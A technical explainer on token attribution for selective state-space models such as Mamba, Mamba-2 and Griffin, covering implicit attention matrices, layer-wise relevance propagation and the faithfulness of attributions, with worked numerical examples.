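# Attributing the Outputs of Selective State-Space Models: Implicit Attention Matrices and Relevance Propagation

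## Selective state-space models and token attribution

A selective state-space model is a recurrent neural network layer that processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps a running summary of the text so far, called the *state*, and uses each new token to determine how much of the old state to keep. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced the best-known design in *Mamba*, and their model of about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on standard language benchmarks. Transformers are the architecture behind most large language models. Their central operation, attention, produces a table of weights linking each token to the others. People have long used these tables as a rough guide to which words a model relied on, but Mamba doesn't produce them.

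Finding out which words in a prompt led a Mamba model to its answer therefore requires another way to compute a *token attribution*, which gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The output might be a classifier's score for "negative review" or a language model's score for one candidate next word. Two families of methods produce such scores for Mamba. One rewrites each layer as a matrix that resembles attention weights, and the other passes the output score backward through the network, splitting it up along the way. Both work on the arithmetic of the Mamba block, so that comes first.

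### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba language model turns each token into a vector of numbers (each slot in the vector is a *channel*), runs the sequence of vectors through a stack of blocks with the same design, and predicts the next token from the result at the last position. Each block does the following:

1. **Projection.** The block multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get two new vectors, each twice as wide as the original. One goes down the main branch, the other down the gate branch.
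2. **Short convolution.** On the main branch, each channel's value becomes a learned weighted sum of its values at this position and a few positions just before it.
3. **SiLU activation.** The block multiplies each number by its own logistic sigmoid, x · σ(x). Large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero.
4. **Selective recurrence (S6).** This is the layer with the state.
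5. **Gate.** The block applies SiLU to the gate branch and multiplies the result, number by number, into the S6 output.
6. **Projection and skip connection.** A last matrix brings the vector back to its original width, and the block adds its own input to the result. Normalisation layers between blocks keep the numbers on a common scale.

Only the convolution and the recurrence move information from one position to another. Every other step treats each token on its own.

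The recurrence runs separately in each channel. Write x_t for the channel's value at position t, after the convolution and SiLU, and h_t for the state, a short list of N numbers. Then

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

with h_0 = 0. The first line erases part of the old state and writes in the new token, and the second reads out the layer's output. Both lines are linear in x and h. What makes the layer *selective* is that the coefficients carry a subscript t, because the model computes them afresh at every position from the current input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write this out: B_t and C_t are linear functions of the input vector at position t, and the step size Δ_t is a linear function of the same vector followed by softplus, a smooth function that keeps it positive. The coefficients in the recurrence are then Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)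 and B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. The matrix A is the exception. Training sets it once and the input never changes it. It is diagonal, so the N numbers in the state never mix with each other, and its entries start at −1, −2, −3 and so on, which gives the state some slots that fade slowly and others that fade fast.

Δ matters most of the four. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with a single number as the state, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence (in its exact form, which uses a slightly longer formula for B̄) reduces to the gate of a classical recurrent network:

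h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

Here g_t = 1 − exp(−Δ_t). A token with Δ = 0.1 leaves about 90% of the old state and enters with a weight of about 0.1, while a token with Δ = 3 replaces about 95% of the state. The step size Δ therefore determines how far the model ignores a token or overwrites its memory with it. B gives finer control over how a token enters each slot of the state, and C over which slots contribute to the output at that position. Δ, B and C are the *selection parameters*.

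Gu and Dao separated the contribution of the selection parameters from that of the gate in an experiment on selective copying, where a model must reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at random among filler. A Mamba block reached 99.8% accuracy with S6 and 56.4% with an older, non-selective recurrence in its place. S6 without any gate still reached 97.0%. They had expected this, since the gate multiplies numbers within one position and cannot affect how information moves along the sequence. This complicates attribution because most of the methods treat Δ, B and C as constants when they assign credit, yet on this task most of the accuracy gain came from letting those parameters vary with the input.

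### Recurrence and attention side by side

In a transformer's attention layer, the output at position i is a weighted average of "value" vectors from the positions it can see. The layer computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector at i with a "key" vector at each j, then applying softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 for each i. These weights are available in memory during the computation. To generate text, the transformer also has to store the keys and values of the entire context, which take up more memory with every token. Gu and Dao observe that attention does not compress its context at all, whereas a recurrent model must fit everything it will later need into a state of fixed size.

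S6 has no step that compares two positions. An early token influences a late output through every intermediate state update, each of which may shrink that influence. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf showed that unrolling the recurrence gives a number for each pair of positions, but these numbers can be negative, and the rows of the matrix they form need not sum to 1.

Because the fixed-size state saves memory on long inputs, widely available language models now use these layers, usually alongside some attention layers. In December 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA described a 30-billion-parameter hybrid in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) followed in April with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in June with 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active at a time. The recurrent layers in this family are Mamba-2, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 swaps pure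 Transformers for a Mamba hybrid*. Mamba-2, a later version of the design, keeps the linear state update and the gate but uses a single input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1 (*From Markov to Laplace*, 2025). IBM's Granite 4.0 consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional transformer layer (IBM, *Hybrid thinking*). Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within each block, as NVIDIA describes in a technical blog post. A method for explaining the outputs of any of these models has to handle both attention and Mamba-2 layers.

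### Faithful scores and plausible ones

Producing a heat-map over a sentence is much easier than knowing whether it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

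Jacovi and Goldberg also use an example to show that usefulness is no evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, yet the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's computation. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because if people could tell by looking how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a large network loses something and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails.

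Researchers usually test an attribution's faithfulness by deleting the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes, but these perturbation tests have their own problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree across tasks or models.

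### Gradient × Input and relevance propagation

The simplest attribution that takes the whole model into account is *Gradient × Input*. For an output f and an input number x_i, the score is

R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes as x_i changes. A token enters the model as a vector, so its score is the sum over the vector's entries.

Gradient times input works exactly for a linear function. For example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ equals 4 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The gradients are 3 and −2, so multiplying each by its input gives scores of 6 and −2. These add up to 4, and the second score is negative because x₂ lowered the output.

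For nonlinear functions, the sum of the scores can be far from the output. At x = 9, the function f = x/(1 + x) outputs 0.9, but the curve has nearly flattened out, so the gradient is 0.01 and the score is 0.09, a tenth of the output. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found a severe version of this problem in LayerNorm, the transformer's normalisation layer, which subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every input leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient in that direction is therefore almost zero, and the scores on the input side sum to almost nothing, however much the layer's output mattered. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that feature attribution often measures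 local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of an intervention a person would care about. They have a stake in this argument because they build models meant to be interpretable from the start, but the x/(1 + x) example supports it.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the requirement that the sum should come out right. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to classifiers of text. The method gives the output neuron a *relevance* equal to the output score, shares that relevance among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The constraint is *conservation*: the total relevance must be the same in every layer,

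f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (input)

How to divide the relevance is a separate choice. Bach and colleagues' basic rule divides it in proportion to what each input fed into the neuron. In the example above, the two inputs fed in 6 and −2, for a total of 4. If the neuron's relevance is also 4, the shares are 4 × 6/4 = 6 and 4 × (−2)/4 = −2. If the neuron sits deeper in a network and receives a relevance of 10 from above, the shares are 15 and −5. In both cases, the shares add up to the neuron's relevance.

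Bach and colleagues are clear that conservation alone does little to determine how relevance should be divided. If the same relevance of 4 is divided by the absolute size of the contributions, the inputs get 3 and 1. These also sum to 4, but the input that lowered the output now gets credit for raising it. The proportional rule can also assign very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If x₂ is 2.9, the inputs contribute 6 and −5.8, which sum to 0.2, and a relevance of 4 splits into 120 and −116. The rule is undefined when the sum is exactly zero, and practical versions of LRP modify it.

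On a linear layer the proportional rule and Gradient × Input give identical scores, and the connection goes further than that. Ali, Schnake and colleagues use the chain rule to rewrite Gradient × Input for any layer as a relevance rule:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i/y_j) · R(y_j)

Checking each component of a network separately shows where relevance is lost. In transformers, this happens in the attention heads and LayerNorm. The fix is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, which makes both components linear. Quantities treated this way are called *frozen coefficients*. Freezing Δ, B and C turns S6 into an ordinary linear recurrence, and this step is the core of the LRP rules for Mamba.

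### The quarrel over attention

Methods that rebuild an attention-like matrix for Mamba raise an old question about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent text models with one attention layer on top and found that the weights agreed only loosely with other measures of word importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation with gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same ordering. They could also swap in very different weights without changing the prediction. For one scathing review, the model gave the same verdict when its attention was moved from "waste" to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one review at a time and separately from the parts of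 the model that compute them, and so had not shown that a trained model would behave that way. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights differed less from the originals than the hand-altered ones had. They then used these weights to guide a simple word-by-word classifier. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on film reviews fell from 0.905 with the original weights to 0.700, though one medical task showed no loss. They concluded that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction and should not be expected to provide the only one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful token scores should use methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that the debate is unlikely to end soon.

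Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) argue in *MambaLRP* that attention-style explanations of Mamba inherit these limitations, and they are partly right. The swapping experiment hardly carries over, because the implicit matrix is the recurrence in another notation, and shuffling its entries would change the computation. The loose correlations are more worrying. Jain and Wallace got much better agreement, 0.65 on the same film reviews, from a model that averaged its word vectors. A likely reason is that each position in the recurrent model already held a blend of its neighbours, so the weight on a position did not correspond to a single word. Mamba blends in the same way, first in the convolution and then in every layer's recurrence. By the second block, the vector at position 5 contains traces of tokens 1 to 4, so a large weight on that position could be due to any of the five.

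## The selective recurrence as an attention-like matrix

Tokens are already blended within a single recurrence, because each output depends on a state that every earlier token has altered. This blending makes a weight on one position hard to interpret. But both lines of the S6 recurrence are linear in the state and the input, so repeatedly substituting the first line into itself eliminates the state and leaves each output as a weighted sum of the inputs. Ali and colleagues do this in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and treat the weights as the layer's attention.

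### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one channel and start from h_0 = 0. The first three states are

h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

Each token enters the state once, scaled by its own B̄, and every later token then multiplies what is already there by its own Ā. Reading out with C_i gives

y_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j, with α_ij = C_i (Ā_{j+1} ⋯ Ā_i) B̄_j

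For j = i the product in brackets is empty, so the entry is C_i B̄_i. For j > i the entry is zero, because the recurrence only runs forwards. The entries form the *implicit attention matrix* α(x), and the layer's output is y = α(x) x. As in a transformer's attention matrix, rows correspond to output positions and columns to input positions.

A small example helps with everything that follows. Let the state be a single number, with A = −1 and B = C = 1 at every position, and let three tokens have step sizes Δ = (1, 2, 0.1) and values x = (1, 0.01, 1). Then Ā = exp(−Δ) is 0.368, 0.135 and 0.905 at the three positions, B̄ is just Δ, and the matrix is

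| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0.135 | 2 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.122 | 1.810 | 0.1 |

The entry 0.122 is token 1's write strength of 1, multiplied by 0.135 at token 2 and by 0.905 at token 3. Multiplying the last row by the inputs gives contributions of 0.122, 0.018 and 0.1, whose unrounded values add up to y₃ ≈ 0.241. The recurrence gives the same result, with states of 1, 0.155 and 0.241.

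For a sequence of L tokens, the full matrix has about L²/2 non-zero entries per channel, and Ali and colleagues list this quadratic growth as a main limitation of their method. But they need only one row to explain one output. If they compute the row leftwards from the last token, each entry can reuse the product from the entry computed before it, so the computation for a row grows in proportion to L.

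### Fixed weights and input-dependent weights

Any linear recurrence unrolls like this, so older models have such a matrix too. In S4, the state-space layer from which S6 descends, Δ, B and C are fixed after training and do not depend on the input. The product of Ā's becomes a power, α_ij = C Ā^{i−j} B̄, which depends only on the distance between the two positions. With Δ = 1 throughout, the example above would have weights of 1, 0.368 and 0.135 at distances 0, 1 and 2 for any three tokens. This is a convolution, which slides one fixed set of weights along the sequence.

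A non-selective state-space layer such as S4 can copy a token from a fixed distance back, but it can't pick out a marked token whose position varies. On the selective copying task, Gu and Dao measured 18.3% accuracy for S4 and 97.0% for S6, both without a gate.

Ali and colleagues sort the earlier models by whether the weights between positions depend on the input. S4 and its variants DSS and S5 use fixed weights. GSS and Hyena, two later designs, do the same but then multiply the result by an input-dependent gate, which rescales each position separately. Among the models they compare, only S6 has weights between positions that change with the input, as a transformer's do. They conjecture, based on intuition, that this is what allows both transformers and S6 to learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

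### Many matrices, with little freedom in each

The formula for α_ij contains an implicit sum over the N numbers in each channel's state. These numbers never mix, so each one produces its own matrix. A layer with D channels therefore has D × N matrices, while a transformer layer has one per attention head. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many matrices as a transformer layer. Their example is a small Mamba vision model with 384 channels and a comparable vision transformer with 3 heads, which gives a ratio of 2,048 when N = 16.

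S6 is less expressive than one might expect from this count. At each position, all the channels share the same B and C, so their matrices differ only through Δ and A. Each matrix is also tightly constrained. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), which introduced Mamba-2, proves that a state-space layer with N state numbers is equivalent to multiplication by an *N-semiseparable* matrix. This is a lower-triangular matrix in which any rectangular block taken from on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, meaning that the block's rows are linear combinations of at most N vectors.

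With N = 1, each row of the matrix keeps the relative weights of the row above. In the example, the last row's weights on tokens 1 and 2 are 0.122 and 1.810, which are 0.905 times the weights in the row above, 0.135 and 2. Position 3 can shrink both weights together, but it can't make token 1 matter more than token 2. A softmax attention head can rank the earlier tokens differently at every position. To do something similar, S6 needs several state numbers with different decay rates, which C can weight differently at each position. The fixed-size state that limits S6's memory therefore also limits the patterns its matrix can have.

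### Query, history and key

Putting the definitions of Ā and B̄ into the formula turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum:

α_ij = C_i · exp(A Σ_{k=j+1..i} Δ_k) · Δ_j B_j

Ali and colleagues interpret this as attention with an extra factor. C_i depends on the token at output position i and acts as a query, while Δ_j B_j depends on the token at input position j and acts as a key. The exponential between them is a *history* term, which depends on every token after j up to and including i. A transformer's attention score has no such term, because it compares positions i and j regardless of which tokens lie between them.

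The March 2024 preprint has a misplaced bracket here, which leaves A outside the exponential. The version published at the ACL conference in 2025 has A inside. With the preprint's formula, the entry 0.122 in the example would be −e^{2.1}, or about −8.17.

Their simplified version of the formula deserves more caution than the formula itself. It replaces softplus with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so tokens with a negative score drop out of the history. The exact formula already splits into three factors without this step, and ReLU approximates softplus poorly at small step sizes. Gu and Dao initialise the layer's offset so that Δ starts between 0.001 and 0.1. Softplus returns such values only for arguments between roughly −6.9 and −2.3, where ReLU gives zero. In the simplified formula, a layer in that range would add no new input to its state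 and forget nothing already there.

A comparison between two positions appears more clearly if each channel has one decay rate a for all its state numbers. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, derive the entry for this case:

α_ij = (x_iᵀ S x_j) · Δ_j · exp(−a Σ_{k=j+1..i} Δ_k)

Here x_i and x_j are the full vectors at the two positions, and S is the product of the learned matrices that produce C and B. The bracket works like a transformer's query-key score. All channels share it, but each scales it by its own step sizes and decay rate. The score arises when the model uses C to read out what it earlier wrote to the state using B, so the recurrence never computes it as a separate step.

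### Departures from softmax attention

Entries of α can be negative because B and C can take either sign, although Δ and the exponentials are always positive. The last row of the example sums to 2.03, whereas a softmax row would sum to 1. Ali and colleagues' published heat-maps show the absolute values of Mamba's entries, rescaled to a common range. This makes the maps easy to compare with a transformer's, but a reader can't tell from them whether a token pushed the output up or down.

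A large entry α_ij does not always mean a large contribution α_ij x_j. In the last row, token 2 has the largest entry, 1.810, but the smallest contribution, 0.018, because its value is only 0.01. The same can happen in a transformer when a large attention weight falls on a small value vector, but the gap can be wider in S6 because nothing caps the entries.

The history term makes token j's weight decay, since every token between j and i multiplies it by a factor below 1. The model can still use distant tokens. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall what had followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. For a single entry to keep a third of its weight over that distance, in a state number with A = −1, the step sizes in between would have to average about one millionth, which is a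 value softplus can produce.

Trained models can even favour the oldest token. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-based language model, Nguyen and colleagues found that the weight on the first token grew with depth and dominated in the later layers. Transformers show a similar pattern, called an *attention sink*. Dao and Gu had listed attention sinks among the problems that softmax seems to cause and that removing it might fix. The Falcon-Mamba result suggests that softmax isn't the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the first token's vector attracts the vectors of later tokens as they pass through the layers. Their proof covers only a simplified model with no convolution or gate, and with the same decay rate and step-size function in every channel. For attribution, the finding is a reason to doubt that large weights in the first column of a deep layer's matrix reflect anything about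 the first token's meaning.

### State-space duality in Mamba-2

In Mamba-2, the single decay factor a_t multiplies a channel's whole state, so the decay comes out of the sum over state numbers:

α_ij = (a_{j+1} ⋯ a_i) · (C_i · B_j)

In matrix form, α = L ∘ (C Bᵀ), where L holds the products of decay factors and ∘ is the entrywise product. If every decay factor a_t equals 1, L is the ordinary causal mask, which keeps each position from using later ones, and the layer is linear attention, a variant of attention without softmax. Dao and Gu describe L as a data-dependent mask that serves the same purpose as a transformer's positional encodings, because it controls how far information travels.

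Dao and Gu call the relationship *state-space duality*, since the same output can come from a running state or from a table of pairwise weights. Mamba-2's training algorithm uses both. It cuts the sequence into short chunks (64 tokens in their sample code), computes the interactions within each chunk in the table form, and carries a state from one chunk to the next. This made it two to eight times as fast as Mamba's own algorithm. It also means that Mamba-2 computes part of its implicit matrix during training. Mamba-2 has far fewer of these matrices than Mamba, because groups of 64 or 128 channels share one. A layer with 1,536 inner channels in groups of 64 has 24 matrices, which is close to the number of heads in many transformers.

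Dao and Gu say in a footnote that the duality holds only for certain kinds of attention. They also prove a converse, that a layer in their family of masked attention can generate a sequence with a memory of bounded size only if its mask is semiseparable. Softmax attention is not in the part of the family that is equivalent to a recurrence.

These matrices are already used for purposes other than explanation. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) studies models that combine attention and Mamba layers to answer questions about video. It derives the same unrolling for Mamba-2 and uses B and C to choose which video tokens to keep. *Mamba-3* (2026), the next version of the architecture, changes the factors again. It makes the state transitions complex numbers, so an old token's weight can oscillate as well as shrink, and adds a form in which several channels feed a shared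 state, which would turn each entry into a small matrix. One can still unroll these recurrences because they remain linear once their coefficients are fixed.

### What a single layer can express

Ali and colleagues claim that one S6 channel can express every function that a single attention head can, and that the reverse is false. Both proofs simplify the setup by treating each token as a single number and dropping the S6 formulas that tie Ā and B̄ to Δ, so that Ā_t can be any linear function of the token.

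The paper uses the task of counting consecutive 1s to show that attention can't do everything S6 can. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the correct outputs are 1, 2, 0, 1. An S6 channel with Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t all equal to x_t solves the task, since each 1 adds one to the state and each 0 resets it to zero. (In the real layer, Ā = exp(ΔA) never reaches zero, so a large Δ only approximates the reset.) The proof that attention can't solve it compares two three-token inputs. After 0, 1, 1 the correct output is 2, and after 1, 0, 1 it is 1. The attention head in the proof has no position information, and the two inputs contain the same numbers and end in the same token, so it must give the same output for both. Real transformers do receive position information, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

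The claim in the other direction holds for attention without softmax, which an S6 channel computes exactly when Ā is 1 everywhere. Ali and colleagues leave softmax out because they take its purpose to be normalising rather than adding expressive power, but they assume this rather than prove it. Elsewhere in the 2025 version they make a narrower claim, which the evidence supports, that S6 is more expressive than causal linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention.

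The counting task also shows that attribution based on weighted contributions can miss a token's influence. In 1, 1, 0, 1, the third token has the value 0, so it contributes α · 0 = 0 to the last output under any weights. But deleting it raises the last output from 1 to 3.

### The erased token

The running example has the same structure with less tidy numbers. Token 2 contributes 0.018 to y₃, about 7.5% of the total and the least of the three tokens. Its step size of 2, though, had already removed 86% of what token 1 left in the state. Changing token 2 in different ways separates the two effects:

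| Change to token 2 | y₃ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | |
| Value set to 0, Δ still 2 | 0.222 | −0.018 |
| Value still 0.01, Δ lowered to 0.1 | 0.920 | +0.679 |
| Value and Δ both set to 0 | 1.005 | +0.764 |

With Δ = 0, the state passes through position 2 unchanged and nothing new enters, so the last line is what the recurrence would compute if token 2 were absent. The contribution of 0.018 correctly measures how much y₃ would fall if token 2's value vanished but the token still erased as much of the state. Most people who ask whether a token mattered want to know what would change if it were removed entirely. Removing token 2 would raise y₃, by about 40 times as much as 0.018.

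In the formula for α_ij, token 2's step size acts as a write strength in its own column and as decay in token 1's column, where it makes token 1 look unimportant. Token 2's erasure of token 1 therefore appears in the matrix as a small weight on token 1. Token 1 has nothing before it to erase, so its contribution of 0.122 is exactly the drop in y₃ that removing it would cause.

Mamba can pair a value of 0.01 with a step size of 2 because it computes each channel's Δ from the token's whole vector. Gu and Dao reason that if a token is to be ignored, it should be ignored in every channel. A token can therefore have a value near zero in one channel and still erase that channel's state because of its values in the others. The channel's matrix has no column for that influence. The large entry of 1.810 does make token 2 stand out, but it depends on the choice B = 1. If B were 0 for token 2, the entry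 would be zero and the token would still erase 86% of the state.

Softmax attention has a milder version of this problem. Removing a token with weight w from a single attention head, with the queries, keys and values held fixed, multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − w). Removing a token with a weight of 0.01 therefore changes the others by only about 1%, and removing a token with zero weight doesn't change them at all. In S6, a token's own weight doesn't limit how much it can change the others. Gu and Dao describe full resets as one of the benefits of selection, for example at the boundary between two unrelated documents in one sequence. Such a boundary token could contribute almost no content to later outputs and still determine which earlier content is available at every later position.

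The example proves that this can happen, but only experiments can show how often it does in trained models. In a full Mamba model, removing a token also changes the convolution and every later layer.

### Exact sums and the choice among them

The equation y = α(x) x is exact only for the input that produced α. Changing the tokens changes the coefficients, so the old matrix no longer predicts the output. For example, removing token 2 raises the weight on token 1 from 0.122 to 0.905. A transformer's attention weights are also specific to one input, but a token's weight at least bounds its effect on the others within the head.

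Exactness is also easy to achieve, because the three weights in the last row of the example have to satisfy only one equation, and infinitely many choices do. The row (0.241, 0, 0) reproduces y₃ exactly and gives all the credit to token 1. More generally, the matrix y xᵀ / |x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs, reproduces the output of any function on any non-zero input, and computing it requires no knowledge of how the function works. In the example, its last row is about (0.120, 0.001, 0.120), which splits almost all the credit equally between tokens 1 and 3.

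Only the implicit attention matrix α meets a stronger condition, which is to give the right output for every x while Δ, B and C stay fixed at their current values. Calling α *the* attention of a Mamba layer therefore depends on the decision to freeze those coefficients. Freezing them is also why α does not show the erasure in the example. Methods that give some credit to Δ do not freeze it, so they produce different scores.

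The same issue arises between a layer and the model's final answer. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) unroll the recurrence in VideoMamba, a Mamba model that classifies video clips. For a given clip, this splits the state that the classifier reads exactly into one term per token. Projecting these terms onto the classifier's weights for a class gives token scores that sum exactly to the class score. However, a normalisation layer before the classifier discards the length of its input vector, so a token that only lengthens the vector receives credit without changing the class score. The part of the classifier's direction responsible for this was 32–44% of the whole over the range of scores they observed. They switched to a direction based on how the score responds as each block adds its output, which also makes the blocks' shares add up exactly. They still describe their token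 scores as first-order estimates, because their method ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones.

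## Matrices for whole layers and other gated linear RNNs

The matrix α describes only the recurrence in the middle of a Mamba block. Its columns correspond to values that have already passed through the convolution, so each column represents a mix of a few neighbouring tokens. Its rows correspond to outputs before the gate rescales them. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), by Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, who had also derived the S6 matrix, extends α to cover the convolution and the gate. It does the same for other gated linear RNNs, which are recurrent layers with a linear state update and a multiplicative gate on the output.

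### The Mamba block as a product of four matrices

Take one channel, and let u be the list of its values on the main branch, one per position, just after the first projection. The rest of the block multiplies u by four matrices in turn:

1. The convolution computes Mu. Row i of M holds the filter's weights in column i and the few columns before it, with zeros elsewhere, so the non-zero entries form a diagonal band.
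2. SiLU multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, which gives ZMu. Z is a diagonal matrix containing the sigmoids of the entries of Mu.
3. S6 multiplies the result by α.
4. The gate multiplies the value at each position by a number from the gate branch. These numbers form the diagonal of W′.

The channel's output is therefore y = Hu, with H = W′αZM. For a single pair of positions,

H_ij = W′_i Σ_{k=j..i} α_ik Z_k f_{k−j}

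where f_d is the filter's weight on the token d places back, and is zero beyond the filter's length. The sum is there because the convolution spreads token j over several positions k, and the recurrence carries each of them forward separately.

The equation y = Hu is exact for the input that produced H, except that Zimerman and colleagues ignore biases. If the convolution has a learned bias b, H omits the term W′αZb, which does not belong to any token.

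H also isn't the layer's first-order approximation, although Zimerman and colleagues introduce the general idea of linearising a layer in those terms. SiLU is the simplest example. At an input of −2, its output is −0.238 and its factor in Z is the sigmoid, 0.119. Multiplying the input by this factor gives the exact output, but the factor doesn't predict the effect of a small change. SiLU's slope there is −0.091, so a small increase in the input would lower the output, even though the factor is positive.

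### What the convolution does to the scores

The three-token example used for S6 had values x = (1, 0.01, 1) after the convolution and SiLU. Suppose the filter puts a weight of 0.8 on the current token and 0.2 on the one before. The main-branch values that lead to x are then u ≈ (1.60, −0.37, 1.69). Suppose also that the gate at position 3 is 0.5. The contributions to the third output depend on how much of the block the matrix covers:

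| Matrix | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (S6 only) | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| αZM (with convolution and SiLU) | 0.415 | −0.280 | 0.106 | 0.241 |
| W′αZM (whole block) | 0.207 | −0.140 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

Token 2's contribution goes from the smallest to the second largest and changes sign. The value at position 2 was only 0.01 because two tokens nearly cancelled there: token 1 supplied 0.2 × 1.60 = 0.32 and token 2 supplied 0.8 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.30. The S6 matrix is applied only to the remainder, while the whole-block matrix separates the two tokens' contributions and multiplies both by the large entry α₃₂ = 1.810. Both rows of scores have the same sum, so the sum is no reason to prefer one over the other. The argument for the whole-block matrix is that its columns refer to the tokens that entered the block.

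The negative score for token 2 agrees with the effect of removing it only because of the sign of its value. The matrix still assigns token 2 no credit for erasing token 1.

The gate halves every entry in the row. Each row has a single gate value per channel, so the gate can't change how the tokens rank within a channel. It can still affect the ranking after the channels are combined, because a channel with a nearly closed gate contributes little. The convolution and SiLU do change the ranking within a channel. In an ablation on a vision Mamba, Zimerman and colleagues found that leaving out the convolution did more damage than leaving out the gate, and leaving out SiLU did very little.

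### Mamba-2's normalisation

Mamba-2 normalises the output after the gate. It divides the values at each position by a measure of their size, computed separately for each *head* (a group of channels). Zimerman and colleagues put the reciprocals of these sizes into another diagonal matrix, N, and get H = N W′αZM.

Each divisor applies to one position and one head, so N rescales whole rows. In an appendix to the ICLR version, Zimerman and colleagues compare this to softmax's role in a transformer, but the comparison is loose because N scales each row according to the size of the head's output, and the resulting entries can have any sum. That size depends on every channel in the head, so a token that feeds only one channel also changes the scale of the others. The matrix leaves out this influence because N, like the gate, enters it as a constant.

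Zimerman and colleagues give the wrong formula for the divisor. They call the step an RMS normalisation, which divides by the root mean square, but their formula subtracts the mean first and so gives the standard deviation. For a head with values 3 and 1, the root mean square is 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1. For y = Hu to hold, N has to contain whichever divisor the layer used.

### Griffin's recurrent unit

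Griffin is a language model architecture that mixes recurrent blocks with local attention, in which each token sees only a limited window of earlier ones. Its recurrent blocks have a convolution and a gate, as Mamba's do, but a simpler core called the RG-LRU. Each channel has a state of one number:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + √(1 − a_t²) · i_t · x_t, with a_t = a^{c·r_t}

Here a is a learned number between 0 and 1, c is a constant, and the layer computes r_t and i_t from the current token's vector with a sigmoid, so both lie between 0 and 1. The decay a_t has the same form as Mamba's exp(ΔA), with c·r_t as the step size and ln a in place of A. Unrolling the recurrence as for S6 gives

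α̃_ij = (a_{j+1} ⋯ a_i) · √(1 − a_j²) · i_j for j ≤ i

Griffin applies no activation between the convolution and the recurrence, so the matrix for the whole block, H = diag(gate) · α̃ · M, has no Z factor. The gate uses GeLU, a smooth activation similar to SiLU.

The square root makes Griffin's entries much better behaved than Mamba's. If every i_j equals 1, the squares of the entries in row i add up to 1 − (a_1 ⋯ a_i)², because consecutive terms cancel, and smaller values of i_j lower the sum. With the decays of the running example, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.905, the last row is 0.114, 0.897 and 0.426, and its squares sum to 0.998. No entry of α̃ can be negative or exceed 1, so any negative entries in H come from the convolution or the gate.

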